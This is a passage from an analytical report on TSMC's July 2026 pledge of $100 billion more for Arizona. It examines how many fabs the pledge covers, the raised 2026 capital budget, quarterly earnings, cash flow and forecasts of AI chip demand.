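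Wei had promised to wait for approval, so the government had presumably agreed to the announcement by 16 July. It probably consented informally, through the discussions he mentioned in June. In public, ministers left the matter to the company. On 1 July Trump said that TSMC had "just announced they're going to double the size" of its Arizona operations, but TSMC had made no such announcement. Taiwan's economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, responded that TSMC itself should confirm any further expansion abroad, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC announces additional US$100 billion investment in Arizona* (2026).

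### Who took credit for the pledge

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* presents the pledge as "a result of the historic deal" with Taiwan in January. In the release, Wei thanked the Trump administration and Lutnick for their support but said the investment was meant to meet strong demand from American customers over several years.

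Taipei's explanation was closer to Wei's. Cabinet spokesperson Michelle Lee said that TSMC was expanding abroad gradually to meet market demand, especially from AI, and that the government had respected this. She pointed to TSMC's plans for 13 more facilities in Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026). Many people in Taiwan worry about losing the industry to the United States, so the government had good reason to describe the pledge as a business decision rather than a concession in a trade deal.

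The January reports partly support the Commerce Department, because they linked four or five more fabs to the trade talks six months before TSMC announced anything. Bloomberg's estimate of the cost was also about right. TSMC and the American negotiators had probably discussed something very close to the July pledge by then. But the talks may not have created the plan, since TSMC could have offered fabs it already expected to need.

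The deal does less to explain why TSMC went ahead in July. By then the Supreme Court had struck down the reciprocal tariffs and the wider chip tariff still had no timetable, so TSMC could have waited. But demand for its chips gave it a reason to build faster. *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) shows that in April TSMC steered its 2026 budget toward the top of the range it had set in January, and Wei told analysts that supply was still very tight. The trade talks probably had more influence than demand on the size of the pledge, but less on TSMC's willingness to go through with it.

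## 16 July 2026, what TSMC announced for Arizona

Wei announced the pledge briefly in prepared remarks, on a call where TSMC also reported a record quarterly profit and raised its 2026 budget. He gave the amount, $100 billion, but did not say how many fabs. The figure of four fabs in most headlines came later in the call, when an analyst pressed him, and Wei said only that it was probable.

### From "several" to "four or more"

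In TSMC's transcript, Wei says the money will pay for advanced packaging plants and "several more semiconductor logic wafer fabs" that use 2nm and newer technologies. Logic fabs make processors rather than memory chips.

UBS analyst Sunny Lin asked how TSMC planned to bring capacity into use in Arizona over the next few years. Wei replied that the schedule would depend on the market. He then raised the number of fabs himself, saying first "Many" and then that "probably additional four or more fabs will be built". Lin asked whether that combined front end (making circuits on wafers) and back end (packaging and testing the finished chips), and Wei said yes.

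His answer changes the meaning of the number, because TSMC calls its packaging plants fabs too. Without Lin's follow-up, most listeners would have understood him to mean four wafer fabs. TSMC corrected another passage when it reissued the transcript in August, but left this exchange unchanged.

Much of the coverage dropped at least one of Wei's qualifications. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona* (2026) referred to "at least four more 2nm fabs", which turns a probable number into a minimum and leaves out both the packaging plants and the newer nodes, such as A16 and A14, that "2nm and below" could include. The article itself mentions packaging. Chan (2026), in *Taiwan's chip superpower just pledged another $100 billion*, kept Wei's uncertainty but described all four as fabrication plants. The Reuters report by Lee, Blanchard and Hung (2026) was closest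 to the transcript. It described four more plants, packaging included, that would "probably" be built in addition to eight already under way or planned.

TSMC has since returned to the vaguer wording on its web page about the Arizona site, where it says it "announced intent" in July to build several more fabs and packaging plants but gives no number.

### Which counts fit together

Before July, TSMC planned six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre, or eight facilities without the research centre. The U.S. Department of Commerce said four more would bring the total to 12, but did not say how many of the four would be fabs.

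Others did specify a split. TrendForce's *TSMC Boosts Arizona Investment by US$100B, Plans 4 More Fabs* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report in which a US official said the money might go to three logic fabs and one packaging plant, depending on market conditions. The Arizona Commerce Authority, the state's economic development agency, described all four as fabs in *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026), which gives a total of 10 fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre.

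| Source | Added fabs | Added packaging plants | Planned total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei, on the call | Split not given | Split not given | 12 or more facilities |
| U.S. Department of Commerce | Split not given | Split not given | 12 facilities |
| US official cited by Bloomberg | 3 | 1 | 9 fabs, 3 packaging plants |
| Arizona Commerce Authority | 4 | 0 | 10 fabs, 2 packaging plants, research centre |

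The first three rows are consistent. Three fabs and one packaging plant make four additions, bring the total to 12 and include both kinds of facility, as Wei said. The state's version also reaches 12 but adds no packaging plant, although Wei had promised some in his prepared remarks. The City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* is nearly the same text, with "12 facilities" in place of the state's breakdown. That removes the doubtful total, but the city still describes all four additions as fabs.

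The state may have had a source for its count. According to TrendForce, Bloomberg also reported an eventual total of 10 fabs and two packaging plants, which Tom's Hardware also attributes to a US official. That total requires all four additions to be fabs, so it contradicts the split of three fabs and one packaging plant. Perhaps TSMC had not settled the split, or officials were using "fab" as loosely as TSMC does. The three-and-one split fits Wei's answer best, but it rests on an unnamed official's account of what might happen.

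"Four or more" also allows for a larger plan, such as four fabs and one packaging plant, which would fit everything Wei said but make 13 facilities instead of the Commerce Department's 12. It probably puts too much weight on a few words, but a strict reading of his prepared remarks requires at least five additions, because "several" fabs normally means three or more and he spoke of packaging plants in the plural. Four new 2nm fabs remain possible, though TSMC did not promise them.

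### Why $25 billion is a poor estimate for one fab

The $100 billion averages $25 billion for each of the four facilities, which are an unknown mix of fabs and packaging plants. Packaging plants need less expensive equipment, so a fab probably costs more than $25 billion.

The table below shows how much the mixture matters, assuming a packaging plant costs $5 billion (an illustrative figure, not TSMC's).

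| Facilities built with $100 billion | Average per facility | Implied cost per fab |
|---|---|---|
| 3 fabs, 1 packaging plant | $25 billion | $31.7 billion |
| 2 fabs, 2 packaging plants | $25 billion | $45 billion |
| 3 fabs, 2 packaging plants | $20 billion | $30 billion |
| 4 fabs, 1 packaging plant | $20 billion | $23.8 billion |

Tom's Hardware says, without giving a source, that a 2nm fab module starting about 20,000 wafers a month costs $25 billion to $35 billion to build and equip. It concludes that $100 billion pays for roughly four. But at those prices four modules would cost $100 billion to $140 billion, and even the lowest figure leaves nothing for packaging, which the same article counts as part of the plan. Three modules would cost $75 billion to $105 billion, which would leave money for a packaging plant over most of that range.

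The size of the fabs is unknown too, because TSMC gave no wafer output. The company also did not say whether the $100 billion would fully equip every clean room or only pay for a first phase. Equipment makes up most of a fab's cost, so the difference could change the result by many billions of dollars.

TSMC's previous pledge is another reason for caution. In March 2025 the same sum was to pay for three fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre, or less than $17 billion per site. The average has risen by half in the 16 months since. Inflation may explain some of the increase, since Wei said in July that TSMC was paying more for its machines. But the two lists of planned facilities differ, and both pledges are suspiciously round numbers, so TSMC may well have chosen a total first and left the exact number of buildings for later.

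### A plan without a published schedule

After Lin, Mehdi Hosseini of Susquehanna also asked for a timeline. Wei again gave no firm schedule but said that TSMC had a plan and was trying to speed it up "as fast as possible". Hosseini took this to mean that TSMC was being flexible but also hurrying. Jeff Su, the director of investor relations, agreed that the company was moving as fast as it could but said that "everything is based on our customer needs".

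These statements are compatible if TSMC intends to build quickly for as long as orders stay strong, but outsiders can't tell from them whether it is late. In July TSMC specified only a range of nodes, which is less detail than it gave in its 2020 pledge. It gave no opening year for any of the new facilities and has not published the plan Wei mentioned. Its chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, also declined to give a capex figure for the next three years, which might have indicated the pace.

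By July TSMC had broken ground on the fourth fab and expected to start work on the first packaging plant in 2027, according to Focus Taiwan's *AIT welcomes TSMC's additional US$100 billion U.S. investment pledge* (2026). That left two fabs and a packaging plant from the March 2025 pledge still to come, before any of the July additions. TSMC has the land and could build several at once, but the first Arizona fab took about three and a half years from the start of construction to volume production. At that speed, a new fab begun early in 2027 would start production in the second half of 2030. The 2030s look more likely for most of the new fabs, as Bloomberg's source expected in January.

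Wei told analysts that he expected very strong demand until "probably 2029, 2030" but was not sure whether there would be a dip before then. The new fabs would therefore start selling chips around the time his forecast ended.

### What binds TSMC to the total

The earnings release that TSMC (2026) issued on 16 July does not mention the pledge. It ends with a "Safe Harbor" notice, named after part of a 1995 American law that protects companies from some investor lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong. In the notice, TSMC warns that results may differ materially from expectations and accepts no duty to update its forward-looking statements unless the law requires it. Su referred to the notice at the start of the call, so the warning also applied to what Wei said about Arizona.

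A notice to investors does not settle whether TSMC owes anything to a government, but the July announcements by the Commerce Department and the Arizona Commerce Authority describe no contract, deadline or penalty for falling short. The Commerce Department uses the word "commitment", but it also calls the $265 billion a "total planned investment".

The known agreements cover much less than that total. The CHIPS award applies only to the first three fabs, and TSMC did not sign the January memorandum. Taiwan's approvals, for $44 billion so far, permit spending but do not require it.

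Nothing announced in July shows that TSMC must invest $265 billion, though there could be unpublished terms. While discussing Washington's support for Intel, Wei said that TSMC "also got the government support, by the way, although we don't announce it". He may have meant only the CHIPS money, which is public, or help with permits. Any further support would probably come with conditions, but he mentioned none.

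Abandoning the plan would still hurt TSMC. It would have a smaller duty-free quota, Trump could respond with new tariffs, and customers who had counted on American production might move some orders elsewhere. Tom's Hardware argues that a pledge tied to demand satisfies the trade deal without committing TSMC to a spending schedule. That fairly describes the pledge's appeal to TSMC, although Washington might lose patience if construction stalled.

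On 4 December Wei announced another $100 billion, which would bring the total to $365 billion, according to Stimson (2026) in *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment*.

### First reactions

The Miami Herald (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that TSMC's American-listed shares fell roughly 5% before the US market opened. They partly recovered and closed down more than 2%. The Daily Upside's *Wall Street Balks at TSMC's $100 Billion Bet on Growing AI Demand* blamed the pledge, which it said had revived fears of overspending on AI and dragged down the rest of the sector.

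The pledge can explain only part of this, because other chip companies fell further. The Philadelphia Stock Exchange Semiconductor Index lost 4.2%, Marvell 8.7% and the memory maker SK Hynix more than 13%. Semafor's *Markets sink on global selloff in chip stocks* (2026) quotes an analyst who had seen "meaningful cracks" in chip shares for weeks. Hedge funds had also been cutting their holdings, according to a Goldman Sachs note cited by The Daily Upside. Investors who feared overspending arguably had more reason to worry about TSMC's higher 2026 budget, which it intended to spend within months, than about the pledge, which had no dates.

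William Li, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, disagreed with investors. He told Chan that TSMC's larger investment plans were "essential to support (its) long-term growth".

In Washington, Commerce Secretary Lutnick predicted that the pledge and the trade deal would create "tens of thousands of American jobs". TSMC expects its first three fabs to employ 6,000 people directly, about 2,000 each. Even four more fabs of the same size would add only about 8,000, so most of the jobs Lutnick predicted would have to be in construction or at suppliers. Nick Marro of the Economist Intelligence Unit told Lee and colleagues that the investment would help anchor the trade agreement, which the Supreme Court's ruling had left in doubt.

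Trump had said two weeks earlier that the United States could have half of the chip market by the time he left office. The new fabs can contribute almost nothing to that goal because his term ends in January 2029, before any of them is likely to open.

Arizona's leaders welcomed the news. In the state's announcement, Governor Katie Hobbs called Arizona "the nation's epicenter for advanced semiconductor manufacturing and innovation", and Sandra Watson, who heads the Arizona Commerce Authority, spoke of a "watershed moment". The authority said the state had attracted more than $314 billion in semiconductor investment since 2020. If that figure includes the new pledge, TSMC accounts for about 84% of it, and much of that money is still unspent. State and city officials did not discuss the obstacles. Tom's Hardware listed labour, water and visas, and expected them to affect the pace of construction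 as much as demand would.

Taipei's response was more defensive. The pledge added to fears that Taiwan would lose its "silicon shield", the idea that other countries are more likely to defend the island against China because they depend on its chips. According to Focus Taiwan, the Cabinet promised to help keep TSMC's most advanced technology at home, partly by securing land, water and electricity for new plants. The economics ministry pointed out that TSMC already ran 19 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan.

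Raymond Greene, who represents Washington in Taiwan as head of the American Institute there, tried to calm the same fears. He argued that Taiwan would remain the anchor of the industry, and noted that its semiconductor output was on course to almost double between 2023 and 2026, from about NT$4.3 trillion to NT$8.4 trillion. Taiwan's industry has thus grown while TSMC expanded abroad, but the figures are weaker evidence for the 2030s, since only one Arizona fab was in production by July 2026.

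On 2 July, economics minister Kung counted 16 fabs and packaging plants that TSMC had announced for Taiwan and said that, however many fabs the United States built, "it won't be that many" (Tseng, Lin and Chao, 2026, *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity*). Two weeks later, TSMC's planned total for Arizona stood at 12, only four fewer. Kung was still right, but the 19 facilities already running in Taiwan were stronger evidence for his claim.

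## The 2026 spending budget of up to $64 billion

On the same call as the pledge, TSMC raised its 2026 budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion. It intended to spend this money by the end of December, whereas the $100 billion for Arizona has no deadline. By the end of June, it had already spent $26.8 billion. Its ability to keep spending at this rate depends on its earnings, which reached a record in the second quarter.

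### Second-quarter revenue and profit

Revenue was $40.2 billion, or NT$1,270 billion, a third more in dollars than a year earlier. Net income rose 77% to NT$706.56 billion, and TSMC reported a gross margin of 67.7%.

Wafer sales made up NT$1,074 billion of the revenue. The table groups them by node, using figures from TSMC's *Consolidated Financial Statements for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

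| Node | Wafer revenue | Share | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nm | NT$32 billion | 3% | New |
| 3nm | NT$321 billion | 30% | +71% |
| 5nm | NT$350 billion | 33% | +21% |
| 7nm | NT$122 billion | 11% | +12% |
| Older nodes | NT$249 billion | 23% | +19% |

This was the first quarter with 2nm revenue, although volume production began in late 2025. The other NT$197 billion was non-wafer revenue, probably mostly from packaging.

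TSMC also divides its revenue by use. High-performance computing, which covers AI processors and other server and networking chips, brought in NT$830 billion, or about 65% of the total. Smartphones accounted for 22%, connected household and industrial devices for 5%, cars for 4% and consumer electronics for 1%. High-performance computing supplied 80% of revenue growth since the second quarter of 2025, so TSMC's ability to pay for new fabs now depends heavily on demand for high-performance computing, which those fabs are meant to serve.

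Profit grew faster than revenue because the cost of making the chips rose only 6% in a year. Depreciation on production equipment fell from 18.8% of revenue to 14.5%, which accounts for almost half of the nine-point rise in gross margin. TSMC was selling many more chips, at higher average prices as it moved to newer nodes, and had finished writing off many of its older machines.

### Profit without the Vanguard gain

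Part of the net income came from a NT$63 billion gain on the sale of shares in Vanguard International Semiconductor, a smaller Taiwanese foundry. In May TSMC (2026) announced that it would sell 152 million of the shares to concentrate on its core business. The sale cut its stake from about 27% to 19%.

Most of that gain, about 70% by a rough calculation, came from revaluing shares that TSMC still owns, not from cash. Before the sale, TSMC had enough influence over Vanguard to value its stake by its share of Vanguard's net assets, at about NT$18 billion. The sale brought in NT$24 billion and ended that influence, so TSMC had to revalue the shares it kept at their market price, which was NT$56 billion.

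The gain added NT$2.24 to earnings per share. With 25.9 billion shares, that is about NT$58 billion of net income, slightly less than the full gain, presumably because of tax. The comparison below uses the first quarter, which held the previous record. The figures come from TSMC's *Consolidated Condensed Balance Sheet* (2026).

| | First quarter | Second quarter, reported | Second quarter without Vanguard |
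|---|---|---|---|
| Operating income | NT$659 billion | NT$767 billion | NT$767 billion |
| Net income | NT$572 billion | NT$707 billion | About NT$648 billion |
| Earnings per share | NT$22.08 | NT$27.25 | NT$25.01 |

Without the gain on Vanguard shares, profit was still a record and 13% higher than in the first quarter, though its year-over-year growth was about 63% instead of 77%. Operating income, which excludes gains on shares, was also a record. During the quarter, TSMC settled insurance claims from a 2024 earthquake, but the amounts were far too small to change the result.

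### How the 2nm ramp lowers the margin

Depreciation will rise from its current low level. In the first half of 2026 TSMC put NT$1,135 billion of machinery into use, more than three times as much as a year earlier. Spread over five years, that adds about NT$57 billion of depreciation a quarter, or 4.5% of second-quarter revenue, though some of this replaces depreciation on older machines that have reached the end of their five years. Depreciation on production equipment already rose 21% from the first quarter to the second.

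Much of the new machinery is for 2nm chips, which so far bring in little revenue. Chief financial officer Wendell Huang expected these chips to lower the company's gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the second half of 2026. TSMC forecast third-quarter revenue of about $45 billion, so a reduction of that size would lower gross profit by $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion. The company expected strong demand and lower costs elsewhere to offset part of this, leaving a gross margin of 65 to 67%. Its overseas fabs reduce the margin separately.

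TSMC's July forecast of 3 to 4 points of 2nm dilution covers only the second half of the year, while its January and April forecasts of 2 to 3 points covered the whole year. The second half should bring in about 55% of annual revenue, so the July forecast equals roughly 1.7 to 2.2 points over the year, which is at or slightly below the bottom of the earlier range.

The effect could last well beyond 2026. N3 entered volume production in late 2022, but in April TSMC expected N3's gross margin to reach the company average only in the second half of 2026, almost four years later. If N2 follows the same path, it will lower the average until about 2029, and A14 should have begun to lower it too by then. TSMC can absorb this because its gross margin was almost 12 points above the 56% minimum of its long-term target.

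### From $52 billion to $64 billion

TSMC changed its spending plans twice in six months, and each time it also raised its forecast for revenue.

| Call | 2026 budget | Forecast revenue growth | Budget as a share of forecast revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | $52 billion to $56 billion | Close to 30% | 33–35% |
| April | Towards $56 billion | Above 30% | About 35% |
| July | $60 billion to $64 billion | Slightly above 40% | 35–37% |

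The January budget was already well above the $40.9 billion that TSMC spent in 2025. Wei said then that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real and that careless investment would be "a big disaster". By July the midpoint of the budget range had risen by $8 billion, or 15%, and the bottom of the new range was $4 billion above the top of the old one.

In July, Wei gave two reasons for the budget increase since January. The main one was that demand kept growing and customers were pressing TSMC for more capacity. The other was that inflation had raised what TSMC paid for its machines. Morningstar's *Taiwan Semiconductor Earnings* links the increase to cloud providers raising their own budgets for 2027.

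Wei did not say how much of the increase was due to inflation. If machines cost 5% more than TSMC had assumed in January and make up between two-thirds and four-fifths of its spending, the original plan would cost about $2 billion more with no added capacity. That would account for a quarter of the $8 billion increase.

Capacity is getting more expensive, and higher machine prices are only part of the reason. TSMC said in January that the equipment for each 1,000 wafers of monthly output costs substantially more for N2 than for N3, and will cost even more for A14. The 2026 budget is about 50% larger than 2025's capital spending, but it will probably buy less than 50% more capacity.

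Some of the increase may also be spending brought forward from 2027, which would raise the 2026 total without necessarily raising the total over several years. In April, Wei said TSMC was moving towards $56 billion partly because it was trying to get its equipment delivered sooner.

### What the money buys

The table applies TSMC's percentages to $62 billion, the middle of the July range.

| Use | Share of budget | Approximate amount |
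|---|---|---|
| Advanced nodes | 70–80% | $43 billion to $50 billion |
| Specialty chips, such as image sensors | About 10% | $6 billion |
| Packaging, testing, masks and other items | 10–20% | $6 billion to $12 billion |

TSMC gave the same percentages in January, so it seems to have spread the increase fairly evenly. But the ranges are wide enough that the share for packaging and the items grouped with it could have doubled from 10% to 20% of the budget without TSMC changing its published split.

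Evelyn Yu of Goldman Sachs asked how much went to packaging alone and suggested that TSMC report it separately. Wei replied that the company needed to be able to move money between wafer production and packaging, depending on which was holding up output. He said some customers' products now needed so much testing that test machines had become scarce, so TSMC had to spend more on those too.

TSMC does not divide the budget by country, so it is hard to tell how much of the $62 billion is for Arizona. The closest figure in its accounts is the capital that the parent company has put into its Arizona subsidiary. This rose by NT$87 billion (about $2.8 billion) in the first half of 2026, to NT$760 billion (about $24 billion). That is essentially all the capital Taiwan had approved before it cleared another $20 billion in July.

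These transfers are an imperfect guide to construction spending because the subsidiary can also spend its own earnings and borrowed money. At the end of June, TSMC was guaranteeing about $10.9 billion of the subsidiary's obligations. Capital and guarantees together come to about $35 billion, or 13% of the $265 billion TSMC has pledged.

### Capex as a share of sales

TSMC's sales were $122.42 billion in 2025. Growth of 40% would raise them to about $171 billion in 2026, and the budget would equal 35 to 37% of that amount.

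| Period | Capex | Sales | Capex as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $29.8 billion | $90 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $40.9 billion | $122 billion | 33% |
| First half of 2026 | $26.8 billion | $76 billion | 35% |
| All of 2026, planned in July | $60 billion to $64 billion | About $171 billion | 35–37% |

Relative to sales, the budget is not extravagant. TSMC is on course to spend twice as much as in 2024, but its sales are growing almost as fast. In October it raised its growth forecast to around 44%, according to SentiSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Ltd. (TSM) Financials*. Growth at that rate would reduce the July budget to 34 to 36% of sales.

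The ratio has a weakness because it compares spending on future capacity with sales from capacity that TSMC paid for years ago. If sales stopped growing in 2027, TSMC would still be paying for new fabs. A budget of $80 billion, for instance, would be 47% of sales if they stayed at $171 billion.

TSMC spent $101 billion in the three years to 2025, and Huang said in July that the total for the next three would be "even more significantly higher". If TSMC kept its budget at the 2026 level in 2027 and 2028, it would spend about $186 billion over the three years.

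### Why the pledge and the budget don't add up

The $100 billion pledge has no schedule, so adding it to the 2026 budget gives a total of up to $164 billion that doesn't cover any specific period.

The $100 billion can't be part of the 2026 budget either, since it is larger than the whole budget. TSMC might spend a little of it in 2026 on design work or permits. But in July it had not yet begun two fabs and a packaging plant from its March 2025 pledge, so the Arizona money in the 2026 budget must be almost entirely for facilities it had promised earlier. Wei gave two reasons for the larger budget, and neither was the new pledge.

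The pledged $100 billion will come out of later budgets, as TSMC builds the new facilities. Spread evenly over three years, it would be $33 billion a year, or more than half of the 2026 budget. Over five years it would be $20 billion a year, about a third, and over ten years $10 billion, about a sixth. A three-year schedule would probably force TSMC to raise total spending sharply or cut back elsewhere. Over ten years, the pledge would fit within budgets no larger than the current one.

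After the call, Morningstar raised its forecasts for TSMC's 2026 to 2030 capex by an average of 22%, mainly because it expects cloud providers to keep spending heavily. It warns that the higher figures depend partly on ASML, which plans to expand its capacity by 30% in 2027 and another 30% in 2028. TSMC said it foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion.

### Whether TSMC can pay from its own earnings

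In the first half of 2026, TSMC's operations generated $46.9 billion in cash. It spent $26.8 billion on capex and $9.0 billion on dividends, which left $11.1 billion, so it didn't need to borrow to pay for its new fabs or dividends. It issued NT$36 billion in bonds and repaid NT$55 billion.

Spending would be harder to cover in the second half. To reach its budget, TSMC had to spend another $33 billion to $37 billion, up to 39% more than in the first half, and it also owed shareholders $10.6 billion in dividends already declared. If its operations again generated $46.9 billion, it would end the half with anything from a $3 billion surplus to a $1 billion shortfall, but would still have at least $10 billion left over for the whole year.

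That estimate was cautious because sales were still rising. According to SentiSense, actual operating cash flow in the third quarter was NT$952 billion, a fifth more than in the second.

TSMC has also managed with less financial leeway than this in the past. The annual figures below come from Stock Analysis' *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (TPE:2330)*, and the 2026 figures come from TSMC's accounts.

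| Period | Operating cash flow | Capex | Capex as a share of cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | NT$1,112 billion | NT$839 billion | 75% |
| 2022 | NT$1,611 billion | NT$1,083 billion | 67% |
| 2023 | NT$1,242 billion | NT$950 billion | 76% |
| 2024 | NT$1,826 billion | NT$956 billion | 52% |
| 2025 | NT$2,275 billion | NT$1,272 billion | 56% |
| First half of 2026 | NT$1,482 billion | NT$847 billion | 57% |

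Capex was lower than operating cash flow in each of these years, even in 2023, when cash flow fell by 23%. If cash flow reached $94 billion in 2026 and then fell by the same percentage, TSMC would have about $72 billion. That would cover capex of $62 billion but leave TSMC roughly $9 billion short of what it needs to also pay about $20 billion in dividends.

TSMC could easily cover such a gap from savings. At the end of June it held $110 billion in cash and marketable securities and owed about $32 billion in bonds and bank loans. It could also postpone orders for machines, as it has left itself free to do in Arizona. A longer slump would be more serious, especially if TSMC had already raised its budget again, because dividends and depreciation on the new fabs would continue while sales fell.

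Customers bear a little of this risk. By the end of June they had paid TSMC NT$234 billion (about $7 billion) to reserve capacity, up from NT$190 billion six months earlier. These payments are closer to deposits than to income, because TSMC may have to refund some of the money or deduct it from later bills.

Government grants made almost no difference in the first half of 2026. TSMC received NT$0.6 billion worldwide, compared with NT$67 billion a year earlier. The American tax credit could be worth far more. It rose from 25% to 35% of qualifying investment at the start of 2026, so every $10 billion of qualifying investment in Arizona could earn TSMC $3.5 billion. It is unclear how much of the new $100 billion will qualify, since TSMC has not said when it will start building.

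## The AI demand behind the spending

TSMC earns enough to pay for its 2026 budget of up to $64 billion, but the money will be wasted if the new fabs stand idle. It is spending this much, and has pledged another $100 billion for Arizona, because it expects AI companies to want far more chips for years. Sales up to November 2026 support that forecast for the near term. There is much less evidence about the 2030s, when most of the newly pledged fabs are likely to open.

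### How TSMC forecasts demand

TSMC has outlined its method on earnings calls but has not disclosed the numbers. It starts with the companies that design chips. TSMC said in January that these companies now begin working with it at least two to three years in advance, so it has a good idea of their product plans.

TSMC then talks to the cloud providers, which run the largest data centres and buy most AI chips. They are customers of the chip designers that TSMC supplies, and by January they were asking TSMC directly for capacity. These talks are valuable because cloud providers know how many processors they intend to install, which is better evidence of demand than the number a chip designer hopes to sell.

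TSMC also compares what it calls bottom-up and top-down estimates. The bottom-up estimate presumably adds up customers' plans for each product, while the top-down estimate starts from the size of the whole market and works out the capacity needed to serve it. Management then has to decide how far to trust each. Wei said in July that he also considers competitors and that the resulting judgement "might not be correct".

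TSMC also checks whether data centres will be ready to use its chips. In July Wei said the company was following the progress of AI data centres, including their locations, buildings and racks (the cabinets that hold servers), so that its chips would not end up in storage. By October it had sent teams to inspect construction and power supply at American sites. Wei said the feedback was good and the cloud providers were well prepared, according to a Chinese transcript of the call published by 张 in *台积电法说会*.

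Such inspections can reveal trouble a year or two ahead, but they can't confirm demand for a fab that opens in 2030 or later, because few of the data centres it would supply are under construction. For those fabs, TSMC has to rely mainly on its top-down estimate, which depends on how large it expects the AI industry to become.

### Why honest forecasts add up to too much

Wei told analysts in July that he believed each customer's forecast, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". He said that chief executives have to be aggressive, so TSMC has to judge the total for itself.

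Double counting is one way for honest forecasts to go wrong. Suppose a cloud provider plans a data centre with 1 million AI processors. Designer A offers a general AI processor and designer B offers one made to the provider's needs. Each expects to win most of the order, and TSMC would manufacture either design. If one wafer yields 25 finished processors, the forecasts look like this:

| Illustrative order | Processors | Wafers |
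|---|---|---|
| Designer A's forecast | 800,000 | 32,000 |
| Designer B's forecast | 600,000 | 24,000 |
| Both forecasts added together | 1,400,000 | 56,000 |
| What the cloud provider will buy | 1,000,000 | 40,000 |

TSMC would prepare 40% too much capacity if it relied on both designers' forecasts, even though neither designer has lied. It can learn from the cloud provider that the two forecasts are for the same order. It might lower the figure again after visiting the site. If the provider has secured power for only 700,000 processors, TSMC needs to make just 28,000 wafers for now.

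A shortage makes the problem worse, because a chip designer that expects to get only part of what it requests has a reason to ask for more. Advance payments discourage this somewhat, but those TSMC held at the end of June equalled only about 4% of the sales it expected for 2026.

### What customers have already bought

Sales are better evidence of demand than forecasts because customers have committed their money. TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $46.7 billion, up 41% from a year earlier and above the top of its forecast. High-performance computing accounted for 68% of that revenue (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

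TSMC's high-performance computing category, which includes more than AI, brought in 58% of its revenue in 2025. TSMC says AI accelerators, the processors that do most of the arithmetic in AI models, brought in a high-teens percentage that year.

Nvidia's sales have grown even faster. In the quarter it reported on 17 November, its revenue doubled from a year earlier to $115.8 billion and its net income was $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Data centres supplied about 93% of the revenue. These results are not fully independent of TSMC's, since both companies record income from the chips TSMC makes for Nvidia. But they show that TSMC's largest AI customers are selling what they order, though a buyer could still leave some processors in storage.

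So far in 2026, both analysts and TSMC itself have underestimated the company's growth. After the July call, analysts expected revenue of $171.6 billion for the year, according to S&P Global (2026), but TSMC's October forecast of about 44% growth implies roughly $176 billion. In January, TSMC had forecast growth of close to 30%.

AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out a task in many steps, are another source of demand. Accelerators run the model, while general-purpose processors (CPUs) run much of the other software an agent uses. In July TSMC said that agents were making CPUs important again in AI data centres, and that almost all CPU designers, across the main architectures, were its customers. In October it also mentioned growing demand for networking chips.

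CPUs and accelerators use the same kinds of leading-edge wafers, so TSMC works with customers to divide its supply between them. TSMC has not said how much it earns from CPUs for agents. The shift could plausibly explain part of the higher 2026 budget, but outsiders can't yet measure how much.

### Forecasts to 2029

TSMC's growth forecasts for AI accelerators cover the five years from 2024 to 2029. The table below also shows what each forecast would imply for 2029 revenue, using 45% for "mid-40s" and 57% for "mid-to-high 50s". The October 2025 entry comes from a summary by the software company VectorShift.

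| Date | Forecast growth a year | Revenue in 2029 compared with 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| January and April 2025 | Approaching mid-40s % | About 6.4 times |
| October 2025 | Slightly above mid-40s % | Slightly more than 6.4 times |
| January 2026 | Approaching mid-to-high 50s % | About 9.5 times |
| July 2026 | "Stronger", with no figure | Not given |

Because growth compounds, the increase from 45% to 57% a year raises expected revenue in 2029 by about half. TSMC made this change within a year, which shows how sensitive its plans are to a forecast it keeps revising.

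TSMC's January forecast for its total revenue now looks too low. The company expected average growth of nearly 25% a year from 2024, which would take sales from $90 billion to about $275 billion in 2029. If sales reach $176 billion in 2026, growth of only about 16% a year would then be enough to meet the forecast. TSMC may expect growth to slow that much, but Wei's remarks in July suggest that the forecast is out of date.

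These forecasts rest mainly on the cloud providers' spending plans, including their higher budgets for 2027. Such budgets are weaker evidence than orders because they also cover land, buildings and power, and because a cloud provider can cut its budget far more quickly than TSMC can find another use for a new fab.

Analysts expect TSMC's capital spending to rise again in 2027. Goldman Sachs forecasts $85 billion and UBS $90 billion, while the average in a Bloomberg survey is $75 billion, according to 张. These forecasts add little independent evidence of demand, because the analysts rely largely on what TSMC and the cloud providers have told them.

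### How large the shortage is

TSMC has never given a figure for the gap between demand and supply. In June Wei called supply "a little bit tight" and described the year's growth as "insane" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). On the July call, Robert Sanders of Deutsche Bank said analysts assumed that demand for 3nm and newer chips was 30 to 50% higher than TSMC could supply. Wei said only that the gap was "very big".

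Evelyn Yu of Goldman Sachs said on the same call that TSMC had earlier planned to expand its N3 and N5 capacity by about 25% a year until 2027. At that rate, TSMC would close a 40% gap in about 18 months if demand stopped growing. Yu also cited growth of about 70% a year in 2nm capacity from 2026 to 2028, and Wei said the plans had since grown. TSMC is therefore adding capacity quickly enough to end the shortage within a few years unless demand continues to rise steeply.

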